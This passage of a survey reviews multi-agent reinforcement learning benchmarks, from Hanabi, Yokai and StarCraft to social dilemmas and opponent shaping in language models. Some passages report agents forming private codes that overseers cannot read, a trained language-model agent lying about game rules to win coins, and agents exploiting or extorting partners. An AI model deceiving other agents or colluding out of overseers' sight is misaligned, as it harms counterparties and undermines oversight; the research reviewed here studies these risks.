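### The successes did not carry over to Yokai

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) proposed another cooperative card game as a harder alternative to Hanabi. Players must sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either reveals a hint card or places one. A hint card may show several colours, and players can place it on a card that matches none of them, so hints can be ambiguous or false. The team can end the game early for a much higher score, but gets no reward if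 the cards are not yet sorted.

High-entropy training, Other-Play and off-belief learning all do very well in Hanabi. In Yokai, all three left a lasting gap between self-play and cross-play, and the best methods in Hanabi were no longer the best. Forkel and colleagues also tried Yokai and could close the gap only by raising the entropy coefficient so far that the agents barely learned to play. If the ranking of methods changes between two cooperative card games, we should be very cautious about applying it to deployed AI systems.

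Wolski and colleagues also used Yokai to compare different implementations of one learning rule, Other-Play. They produced 22 versions by changing details such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight joint policies with each. They discarded the 11 versions that scored below 5 in self-play, so the nearly equal cross-play scores within and across implementations come only from the other 11.

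Discarding weak agents made sense, since a team with an incompetent member fails whatever conventions it uses. But a deployed AI agent may not be able to discard a badly built partner. One team also wrote all 22 versions, so they probably differ less than products from separate companies would.

### How close is the match?

On the six questions, Hanabi resembles AI systems coordinating with unfamiliar partners in some respects but not others. The right-hand column describes the case people usually have in mind, in which two companies' AI agents have to work together on a task.

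| Question | Hanabi | Two companies' agents on a joint task |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goals are shared or opposed? | All players share one score | The task is shared, but the companies' interests may differ |
| Who trained the agents? | Separate runs, usually of the same program | Separate companies with no agreed training method |
| How open-ended are actions and messages? | At most 20 kinds of move with two players, ten of them hints | Free text, computer code and tools |
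| Can the agents harm outsiders? | No, there are none | Yes |
| What do the agents already know? | Nothing except what they learn from the game | Much of what people have written, including conventions |
| Can the agents make binding commitments? | No, and they don't need to | Perhaps, through contracts or software |

Hanabi is well suited to isolating how competent agents with the same goal can still misread each other. If agents fail together in Hanabi, greed or deceit wasn't the reason, but this also means the game can't show what happens when those are present. The rules require hints to be true, and players have no motive to mislead their partners anyway. If an agent learns to trust every hint, that habit would be dangerous in a negotiation.

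A private code that lets two agents understand each other perfectly is a success in self-play, but it would be a serious problem if the person responsible for checking the agents' work couldn't understand it. Hu and colleagues' table of which actions follow which hints is a simple way to find such a code, and the idea could help researchers who study collusion, at least among agents with a short list of possible messages.

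### Do language-model agents still have the problem?

Language models share a background that Hanabi agents lack, so one could reasonably expect them to have much less trouble coordinating with unfamiliar partners. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in nine small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. They told the models that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high cross-play score.

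One was the cat-and-dog game, set up so that showing the animal took 5 off the payoff and a careful pair could always earn 5. Pairs of different models earned much less. In one failure, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer one code, but chose "light on means cat" anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "light on means dog" as the natural reading.

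Even two copies of the same model may not treat the same move as natural. Hayler and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical instance of themselves. GPT-5.2 then showed Bob the animal only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so its signal carried no information.

Newer and larger models are not reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B played the safe strategy, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 choose it more often. The same failure occurred in a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours and three numbers. The player receiving a hint often assumed it should play every card its partner pointed out, which the partner had not meant.

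Shared language sometimes helps unfamiliar partners coordinate. In one game, models that wrote programs to play for them nearly always matched A with 1 and C with 2, because letters and numbers both have a standard order. Older zero-shot methods can't use the names, so they choose a safe option with a lower reward. But labels can also create a second reasonable choice. In another game, one lever gave a slightly higher reward than the rest, and a different lever was marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Alphabetical order can also differ between languages, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

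Language models therefore have the same kind of problem as Hanabi agents, but for a different reason. A self-play agent learns its conventions by practising with one partner, whereas a language model already knows many plausible conventions and picks one without checking that its partner would pick the same one. Shuffling labels during training, as Other-Play does, isn't an obvious fix for language models, because their main advantage is that they understand labels.

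The idea behind Other-Play has transferred better than the algorithm. Hayler and colleagues put something close to its test into plain English, in a short instruction telling models to avoid any signalling convention that they could swap for an equivalent one. Models given this instruction consistently chose the safe option in the cat-and-dog game. Failure rates fell in six of the nine games for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The instruction helped much less when models wrote programs instead of choosing each move. It also made some agents too cautious, so they kept taking the safe option in games where they could have built up a convention as they played.

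In the cat-and-dog game, the light is the only way to communicate without a penalty. Two agents that could write to each other might agree on its meaning in one sentence, so these results apply most directly where communication is slow, difficult or impossible, as when two self-driving cars meet in a narrow tunnel. But agents with a chat channel have a reason to ask what a signal means only if they detect that it is ambiguous, and GPT-5.2 treated its own interpretation of the light as the natural one.

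## Does StarCraft test the coordination that groups of AI agents need?

In a full game of StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Researchers have made two different problems out of it. One is the full game, which was played by AlphaStar, a system from the AI company DeepMind. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls it the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without any restrictions on the game. But a single controller gave orders to AlphaStar's whole army, so it had no teammates to coordinate with.

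The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) leaves out StarCraft's resources and bases and gives every soldier its own agent. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes 14 battles in which up to 27 agents fight an army that follows the game's built-in script. An agent sees only the area around it, can't send messages, and can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy within range. The team shares a reward for damage, kills and winning.

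Good play seems to need teamwork. Soldiers should shoot the same enemy until it dies, without firing more shots than they need to kill it. In one battle, six soldiers have to block a narrow passage so that 24 enemies can't surround them. Rashid and colleagues tried a simple script that sent the whole team against the nearest enemy, and it did fairly badly.

### Training together, acting apart

Most work on SMAC uses centralised training with decentralised execution. The learning program has access to the whole battlefield and every agent's observations during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations.

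QMIX, the method that Rashid and colleagues introduced, shows how this works. Each agent $a$ learns a value $Q_a$ for each of its possible actions. A second network, which the researchers can discard after training, combines these into $Q_{tot}$, an estimate of the return the whole team will get. The combination has to satisfy one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a$$

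In words, the team's value never falls when one agent's own value rises. So if every agent picks its own highest-valued action, the team gets the combination with the highest $Q_{tot}$. Ten agents with ten actions each can find that combination among ten billion by checking only 100 values.

An earlier method, value decomposition networks, added the agents' values together. Rashid and colleagues built a small game to show a limitation of this approach. One agent chooses between two options for the team. The first always gives a reward of 7, and the second gives 8 if both agents then pick the right action. The earlier method estimated the best result of the second option at 6.51, so it chose the first and got 7. QMIX estimated the best result correctly, chose the second and got 8.

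QMIX's condition also rules some payoffs out. Here is one that Rashid and colleagues give, with names added for the actions:

| | Soldier 2 retreats | Soldier 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 retreats** | 2 | 1 |
| **Soldier 1 attacks** | 1 | 8 |

Soldier 1 should attack if soldier 2 attacks (8 rather than 1) and retreat if soldier 2 retreats (2 rather than 1). But $Q_1$ puts soldier 1's actions in a single order. If attacking ranks higher, the condition requires it to be at least as good for the team as retreating whatever soldier 2 does, which is false when soldier 2 retreats, because 1 is less than 2. If retreating ranks higher, the condition fails when soldier 2 attacks, because 1 is less than 8, so no values of $Q_1$ fit the table.

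QMIX still learns to attack in this game, because it gets the maximum right even though it gets other entries wrong. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that the restriction can stop QMIX from learning the best policy in other cases. The lever game has the same structure, since the best lever depends on which one the partner pulls at the same moment. So QMIX, a leading method on the field's most popular cooperative benchmark, can't represent the payoffs of one of the simplest coordination problems, though two agents that train together may still settle on a lever.

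### Winning without looking

By 2022, algorithms were winning nearly every battle in SMAC. *SMACv2* suggested that many of the battles were too predictable. If a battle always starts and unfolds the same way, a team can win by repeating a fixed list of moves. Rashid and colleagues had listed randomness among SMAC's features, because the enemy's behaviour and the delay between shots both vary, but that doesn't show that a team has to respond to this variation to win.

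To find out, the researchers trained agents that received only the time and their own ID number, and compared them with agents that received the usual observations. They used two popular methods, QMIX and multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO). Stalkers, zealots and the other names below are types of soldier.

| Battle | How the agents without observations did |
|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | With MAPPO, as well as agents with observations |
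| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | The same |
| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | The same |
| 20 zerglings and 4 banelings on each side | The same |
| 8 marines against 9 | High win rate, but well below agents with observations |
| 27 marines against 30 | The same as for 8 against 9 |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | MAPPO learned nothing, QMIX did well |
| 5 marines against 6 | Neither method learned a good policy |
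| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | Neither |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | Neither |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | Neither |

The last four were the only SMAC battles in which agents without observations failed completely. A second experiment also suggested that observations often matter little. The researchers hid every feature of the battle from a new network and used it to predict the values that a trained QMIX team assigned. On all but one of the maps they tested, the network's typical error was below 12% of the average value.

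The agents in the first experiment still had some information about the battle, because the researchers let each agent keep SMAC's list of its currently legal moves. An agent can attack only enemies within range, so the list reveals which enemies are near. The result therefore shows that agents can win many SMAC battles with very little information, rather than with none.

To remedy this, SMACv2 picks each team's soldiers and starting positions at random before every battle. The two armies start either facing each other or with the enemies surrounding the team. SMACv2 also gives each type of soldier its true sight and attack range from the game. With these changes, agents without observations failed to learn a good policy on any map. QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half of the battles between equal armies, but very few when 20 agents faced 23 enemies.

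Randomness makes agents look at the battlefield, but it doesn't make them need each other's information. They need it when one agent sees something that matters to another's choice and that the other can't work out for itself. SMACv2 includes a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle. This version, which also removes the list of legal moves, is closer to testing what people usually mean by coordination. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these battles when every agent could see every enemy in range, but they struggled when only the first agent to spot an enemy could see it.

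### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues compared agents with and without memory as part of a wider audit of cooperative benchmarks. They trained agents with MAPPO and with its independent version, IPPO, in which each agent learns without the central view, and ran every set-up ten times. They then applied six diagnostics:

- The memory gap is the difference that memory makes to the return.
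- History relevance measures how much an agent's past tells us about its next action, beyond what its current observation tells us.
- Observation relevance measures how much the current observation alone tells us about the action.
- Private information flow measures how much one agent's information helps to predict a teammate's action.
- Action coupling measures whether agents' simultaneous actions go together more than their observations would explain.
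- Directed information measures whether one agent's past helps to predict what a teammate does later.

All but the first use mutual information, written $\mathbb{I}(X; Y)$, which is the average amount that knowing $X$ tells us about $Y$. Private information flow from agent $i$ to agent $j$, for example, is

$$\mathbb{I}\big(\tau^i_{t-1}, O^i_t \,;\, A^j_t \;\big|\; \tau^j_{t-1}, O^j_t\big)$$

Here $\tau_{t-1}$ is an agent's history up to the previous step, $O_t$ is its current observation and $A_t$ is its action. The terms after the bar are what agent $j$ already knows. If the result is zero, agent $i$'s information does not improve a prediction of $j$'s action.

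Such estimates can come out above zero by chance. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, which destroys any real connection, and counted a result only if it beat the shuffled version. They were generous in another way, because a scenario passed if any agent under any of the training methods showed the property. The table gives the number of scenarios that passed:

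| Benchmark | Memory helps | Teammate's information predicts actions | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple particle worlds | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| StarCraft-style, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| StarCraft-style, SMACv2 type | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Simulated robots | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
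| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked, a cooking game | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked, second version | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| **All** | **16 of 37** | **26 of 37** | **24 of 37** | **30 of 37** |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios, which makes the benchmarks look slightly worse than they are. The five scenarios from the original Overcooked hide nothing from the players, so memory should not be expected to help there. Memory helped in half of the other 32.

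StarCraft does better than SMACv2 would suggest, since memory helped in all 12 of the StarCraft-style battles. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding. Tessera and colleagues used a faster imitation of SMAC, and they compared agents with and without memory, all of which could see the battle. Memory might also help an agent track how long a battle has lasted, which it needs to know to play back a fixed list of moves.

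In Hanabi, by contrast, memory brought no significant gain, and one player's information didn't help to predict the other's actions, which is odd for a game that depends on hints. Tessera and colleagues say that MAPPO and IPPO failed to make good use of memory in Hanabi, so the result probably reflects the two algorithms more than the game. They also warn that all the audit's diagnostics describe what agents learned under these two common methods, and that a stronger or weaker algorithm might produce different results. An audit like this can show that agents scored well without a certain ability, but not that the ability wouldn't help on the benchmark.

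The audit also casts some doubt on SMACv2's remedy. Private information mattered in two-thirds of the original maps and two-thirds of the SMACv2-type maps, so the redesign may not have made agents more dependent on each other. But there were only three SMACv2-type maps, so one different result would have changed the comparison greatly.

The particle worlds are tiny, but they were the only group in which every scenario passed every test. In one, a speaker that can't move knows where a listener should go and can tell it only through a narrow channel. The speaker's past strongly influenced the listener's later moves. In another, two agents have a much wider channel and get the information they need again at every step, and they mostly reacted to what they currently observed. How agents coordinated depended more on who knew what than on how complicated the world was. This finding is probably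 more useful than any of the scores to someone designing a test for teams of language-model agents.

### Equal scores, different teamwork

Even if a benchmark requires coordination, its score may not show how well a team coordinates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that methods can overfit to SMAC's fixed maps and recommends reporting more than the team's return. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) tested how much the return can leave out. They didn't use StarCraft, but their methods included QMIX and MAPPO.

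In their main environment, agents choose tasks on a map, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. The researchers made 276 comparisons between pairs of methods across nine versions of the environment. In 121 of them, the two methods' average returns were within 1% of each other. But in 38 of those 121, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns as the other's, and in 31, one method's agents chose the same task at least twice as often.

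The lack of a penalty for clashing seems to explain only some of the clashes. Cardei and colleagues retrained three methods with a penalty for each agent that lost its turn, and clashes fell by 22.4% for one method, 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for the third. The return from the tasks themselves changed by less than 0.4%, so looking only at the return would have missed the improvement.

A measure of teamwork can also mislead, because robots that hardly do anything rarely get in each other's way. In a simulated warehouse, MAPPO's robots almost never blocked each other but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, while IPPO's robots blocked each other more often and made 2.7. Cardei and colleagues therefore recommend reading such measures together with the return, and they admit that choosing the measures takes judgement. All their environments involve moving around a space, so they leave negotiation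 and communication-heavy work to others.

The same problem could easily arise with language-model agents. Two teams might fix the same number of software bugs, even though the agents in one team keep undoing each other's changes. Someone counting only the fixed bugs would not notice these conflicts, which might start to matter only when a company runs many more agents.

### One designer, one reward, one enemy

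SMAC's closest counterpart among advanced AI systems is a group of agents that one company runs on a task of its own.

| Question | SMAC | One company's team of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goals are shared or opposed? | The team shares one reward, and the enemy is a script | One task, if the company specifies it consistently |
| Who trained the agents? | One program trains the whole team together | Perhaps one developer, but not necessarily as a team |
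| How open-ended are actions and messages? | 7 to 70 moves, depending on the battle, and no messages | Free text, computer code and tools |
| Can the agents harm outsiders? | No, only enemies they are supposed to kill | Yes |
| What do the agents already know? | Only what they learn from the battles | Much of what people have written, and perhaps that they are being tested |
| Can the agents make binding commitments? | No, and they don't need to | They have little need to while they share a goal |

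Having one designer matters most, because centralised training assumes that one party owns all the agents and can see everything they observe while they learn. That assumption is reasonable for a warehouse full of robots, or for the fleets of machines that worry the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Two competing companies would not usually give each other that access, so QMIX can't be used to teach coordination to the agents that Hanabi researchers have in mind.

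Like Hanabi, SMAC has one shared reward and no outsiders, so it can show miscoordination but not conflict or collusion. The harder version of SMACv2 encourages agents to signal to each other through their movements, which could produce private codes like those in Hanabi.

The fixed enemy is easier to change, and several groups have done so. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the script with other learning algorithms, so that teams fight either one rival method or a mixture. *MARPO* (2025) describes SMAC-Hard, which switches at random between several scripted strategies. In *HLSMAC*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that SMAC mainly tests the handling of individual soldiers, and they add 12 battles based on classical Chinese stratagems, some of which involve deceiving the enemy. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), which is not based on StarCraft and is also open to language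 models, has a monthly tournament between teams and eight hand-made scenarios. Each scenario has a known way to win, and a team that fails one probably lacks the skill it was made to test. These benchmarks test coordination better, but each team still has one shared goal, so they don't add the other two failures.

### AlphaStar's league

The StarCraft work with the most plausible use for AI safety was done on the full game and is about finding a strong agent's weaknesses. This matters whether or not the agent has teammates.

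An agent that trains only against its latest self can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, and never become hard to beat. AlphaStar's designers kept a league of past and present agents instead. As *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains, each agent began by imitating human games, and the league then had three types:

- Main agents, which the designers wanted to make as strong as possible, played against themselves and everyone else in the league.
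- Main exploiters played only against current and earlier main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters played against the whole league, to find weaknesses that its members had in common.

An exploiter only has to beat its target, so it could win with a trick that any other opponent would see through. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes how the trained exploiter then joins the opponents that the main agent practises against, so the main agent has to learn to deal with the trick. The designers also reset exploiters from time to time to their starting point, the imitation of human play, so that the exploiters would look for new weaknesses. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), resetting the league exploiters helps to expose "global blind spots", which are weaknesses that the whole league shares.

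Suppose a company wants to know how its purchasing agent can go wrong. Testing it against ordinary sellers would show how it usually behaves. An exploiter would be a seller trained only to get this agent to overpay, and it might discover that the agent gives in after the tenth polite refusal. The company could then train the agent against that seller. A league exploiter would look for tricks that work on many companies' agents, which is a serious concern if most of them run on a few underlying models. This use of the league extrapolates from a zero-sum game, where a win for the exploiter is easy to recognise. An exploiter can only learn to cause failures that somebody can score. Overpaying is easy to measure, but secret collusion between two agents is not.

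Failing to find an agent's weaknesses is also weak evidence that it is safe. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of league training with its own StarCraft agents, notes that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agent as training went on. The main agent may have had few weaknesses left, or the exploiters may just have had too little time to find them because they kept starting again. In the TStarBot-X league, exploiters that kept training without a restart stayed competitive with the main agent. These exploiters made up 452 of the 583 agents the league produced in 57 days, so a serious search for weaknesses took a large share of the effort.

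## Do sequential social dilemmas resemble conflict between AI systems?

Sequential social dilemmas give each agent its own reward, unlike Hanabi and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, so they are an obvious place to look for conflict between AI systems.

### From one choice to many moves

In the simplest social dilemma, two players each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. A player gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma if

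$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S$$

The first two conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection and better than cooperating with a defector. The third makes it better than taking turns to exploit each other. The last gives players a reason to defect, which is greed if $T > R$ and fear if $P > S$. Three classic games meet the conditions:

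| Game | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 4 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

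A fishing fleet, though, decides every day where to go and how much to catch, and "overfishing" describes the whole pattern rather than a single choice. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated cooperation and defection as properties of policies, which agents have to learn over many moves. To test whether a simulated world was a social dilemma, they trained some agents in conditions that made them peaceful and others in conditions that made them aggressive, then played them against each other and checked whether the average rewards satisfied the inequalities.

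### Scarcity and aggression

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so the only reason for an agent to do it is to have the apples to itself.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps in different versions of the game. The agents had no built-in hostility, but they learned to be aggressive when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. They were less aggressive when apples were plentiful, because neither agent could collect them fast enough to leave the other short.

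In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves learned to hunt together more often when the bonus for a joint catch was larger.

Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, even though both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks being better at learning the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone.

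These networks had only two layers of 32 units, so neither result is much of a guide to modern systems. The explanation is more useful, because it suggests that predicting whether more capable agents will conflict more requires knowing whether today's agents lack the skill to cooperate or the skill to be aggressive.

### A recovery without restraint

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied an early version of Commons Harvest. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four apples are close by, a 1% chance if there are one or two, and no chance if there are none. An area that agents strip bare therefore stays bare until the game resets. An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases:

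- For about 900 episodes the agents were clumsy, and apples stayed plentiful.
- The agents then became good at harvesting and stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
- After about 1,500 episodes the harvest recovered, and it eventually passed its original level slightly.

The recovery came from agents learning to hit each other with a beam that removes its target for 25 steps, rather than from restraint. As a result, fewer of them were picking apples at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the harvest was much less sustainable.

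Perolat and colleagues measured peace, equality and sustainability as well as the group's total reward. The peace measure showed that the agents were fighting, whereas total reward alone would have suggested that they had learned to share. In a version where only one of twelve agents could fire, that agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. On maps with walled areas that were easy to defend, rewards became more unequal because the first agent to learn how to exclude the others could take most of the apples.

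### Rewarding fairness and influence

One remedy is to change what the agents want. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics that makes agents dislike inequality. With $N$ agents, agent $i$'s own reward $r_i$ becomes

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

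The $\alpha$ term penalises falling behind, which the researchers compare to envy, and the $\beta$ term penalises getting ahead, which they compare to guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0, so guilt reduces the defector's payoff to $4 - 4\beta$. If $\beta$ is greater than 0.25, this is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and greed is no longer a reason to defect.

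Hughes and colleagues got their best results with a $\beta$ of only 0.05, which would not be enough in the table. But in the long games their agents compare running totals of recent rewards, so an agent that gets ahead keeps being penalized. The penalty also starts at once, rather than when the apples run out, which makes it easier to learn from.

In groups of five, guilt worked best in Clean-up, where an agent has to stop picking apples in order to clean the river. Envy worked best in Commons Harvest, where even one envious agent improved the outcome by punishing those that took too much. However, the agents had to see one another's rewards, and their designers had to give them these preferences. A company whose agent competes with others has little reason to make it averse to outperforming them.

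In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents a bonus reward for influencing others. At each step, an agent estimated how another agent would have acted if the first had made a different move. The bonus grew with how much the other agent's behavior would have changed. In Clean-up, one agent learned to move only when pursuing an apple, so others could infer from its movements that there were apples they couldn't see. The groups' total reward rose in both Clean-up and Commons Harvest.

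Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that one agent's influence on another can be harmful. They argue that the danger disappears if agents influence each other only through messages, because a listener can ignore any message that doesn't help it. That argument is reasonable for an agent that learns what messages mean from its own rewards, but it is less reassuring for a language model, which may believe a message before it has any experience of the sender.

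### Opponent shaping

An ordinary learner treats the other agent as part of its surroundings. In opponent shaping, an agent accounts for how its own actions change what the other agent learns. The best-known method comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) and goes by the initials LOLA. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and $J^1$ and $J^2$ their expected returns. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta^1$ to raise $J^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$. In the account given by *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), restated here for returns, a LOLA agent instead raises

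$$J^1\big(\theta^1,\; \theta^2 + \eta \nabla_{\theta^2} J^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)\big)$$

The second argument is the other agent's policy after one learning step of size $\eta$. Because that step depends on $\theta^1$, the LOLA agent can choose its behaviour partly to influence what the other agent learns.

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma ten times. If the first always defects, the second learns to defect too. But if the first plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the second's last move, the second gets 30 points by always cooperating (3 per round) and only 13 by always defecting (4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat, while ordinary learners usually end up defecting.

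A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself.

### Training language models on social dilemmas

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models from several families by ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player games. The models became greedy in all three, even though they had already been trained on a great deal of text about fairness and cooperation. The paper, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, is the best-documented work so far on opponent shaping for language models.

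The richest game is Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests. Giving all the coins to the player who values them more produces 100 points, or an average of 50 per player. If both ask for everything, they get five coins each, and the average is

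$$\frac{5 \times 10 + 5 \times 1}{2} = 27.5$$

After ordinary training, the models told each other their hands honestly and then both asked for everything.

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large models. Piche and colleagues used a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment. A move's advantage $A_t$ is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training strengthens a move in proportion to its advantage for the agent itself, $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment instead uses

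$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$$

Here $A^2_t$ is the move's advantage for the other agent, $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term, and the sum measures how well the agent has done recently, with a negative value if it has done badly. The agent learns to reciprocate both help and harm, because training strengthens moves that help the other agent when the sum is positive and moves that hurt the other agent when it is negative.

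The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The greedy agents received ordinary training, and the unconditional cooperators were trained to maximise the players' combined reward.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator with its own kind | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Unconditional cooperator with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
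| Advantage Alignment with its own kind | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained to maximise their combined reward earn the most when they play with each other, but other agents can easily exploit them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earn somewhat less together but are harder to exploit. They also exploit, to some extent, partners who never retaliate.

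Piche and colleagues then trained new agents against fixed opponents, which did not learn. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to lie. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore have the coins, and the larger model went along with it. So an agent may act on a harmful message even when it is free to ignore it. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent found no way to exploit its opponent and learned to cooperate.

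The method is still fragile. Two of the eight training runs ended with greedy agents. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires the other agent's advantage estimates, which a company has when it trains a model against copies of that model but not when the other agent belongs to a competitor.

An agent can also use opponent shaping to exploit its opponent. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, let a small language model observe how its opponent's behaviour changed over several rounds of learning, and rewarded it for its total score over the whole period. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it earned 3.96 per round while its opponent earned 0.10. Two ordinary learners earned 1 each, which the exploited opponent could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. In the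 Stag Hunt, where both players want the same outcome, the same technique raised both players' scores to 3.96, from an average of 1.30. The models could only choose between two moves, so it is unclear what shaping would look like between agents that can write.

These effects may not require a special algorithm. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models, against a wide range of partners. The agents began adapting to their partners within a single game. This made them vulnerable to extortion, and the pressure they put on each other led them to cooperate.

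### When agents disagree about what is fair

In most of these games, what counts as cooperation is fairly clear. Even in Trust-and-Split, each player gets the winning hand equally often on average, so the plan that produces the most points is also fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that such games leave out a large part of the problem. For example, countries negotiating over the climate may all want an agreement but fail to reach one because they disagree about who should pay.

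They sort the problems by whether the players disagree and whether there is a natural compromise. In each example below, the players get the payoffs shown if they choose the same outcome and nothing otherwise.

| Type of problem | The two outcomes | Do the players disagree? | Natural compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | (1, 1) or (1, 1) | No | None needed |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | (3, 2) or (2, 3) | Yes | Toss a coin that both can see |
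| Asymmetric bargaining problem | (4, 1) or (2, 2) | Yes | None |

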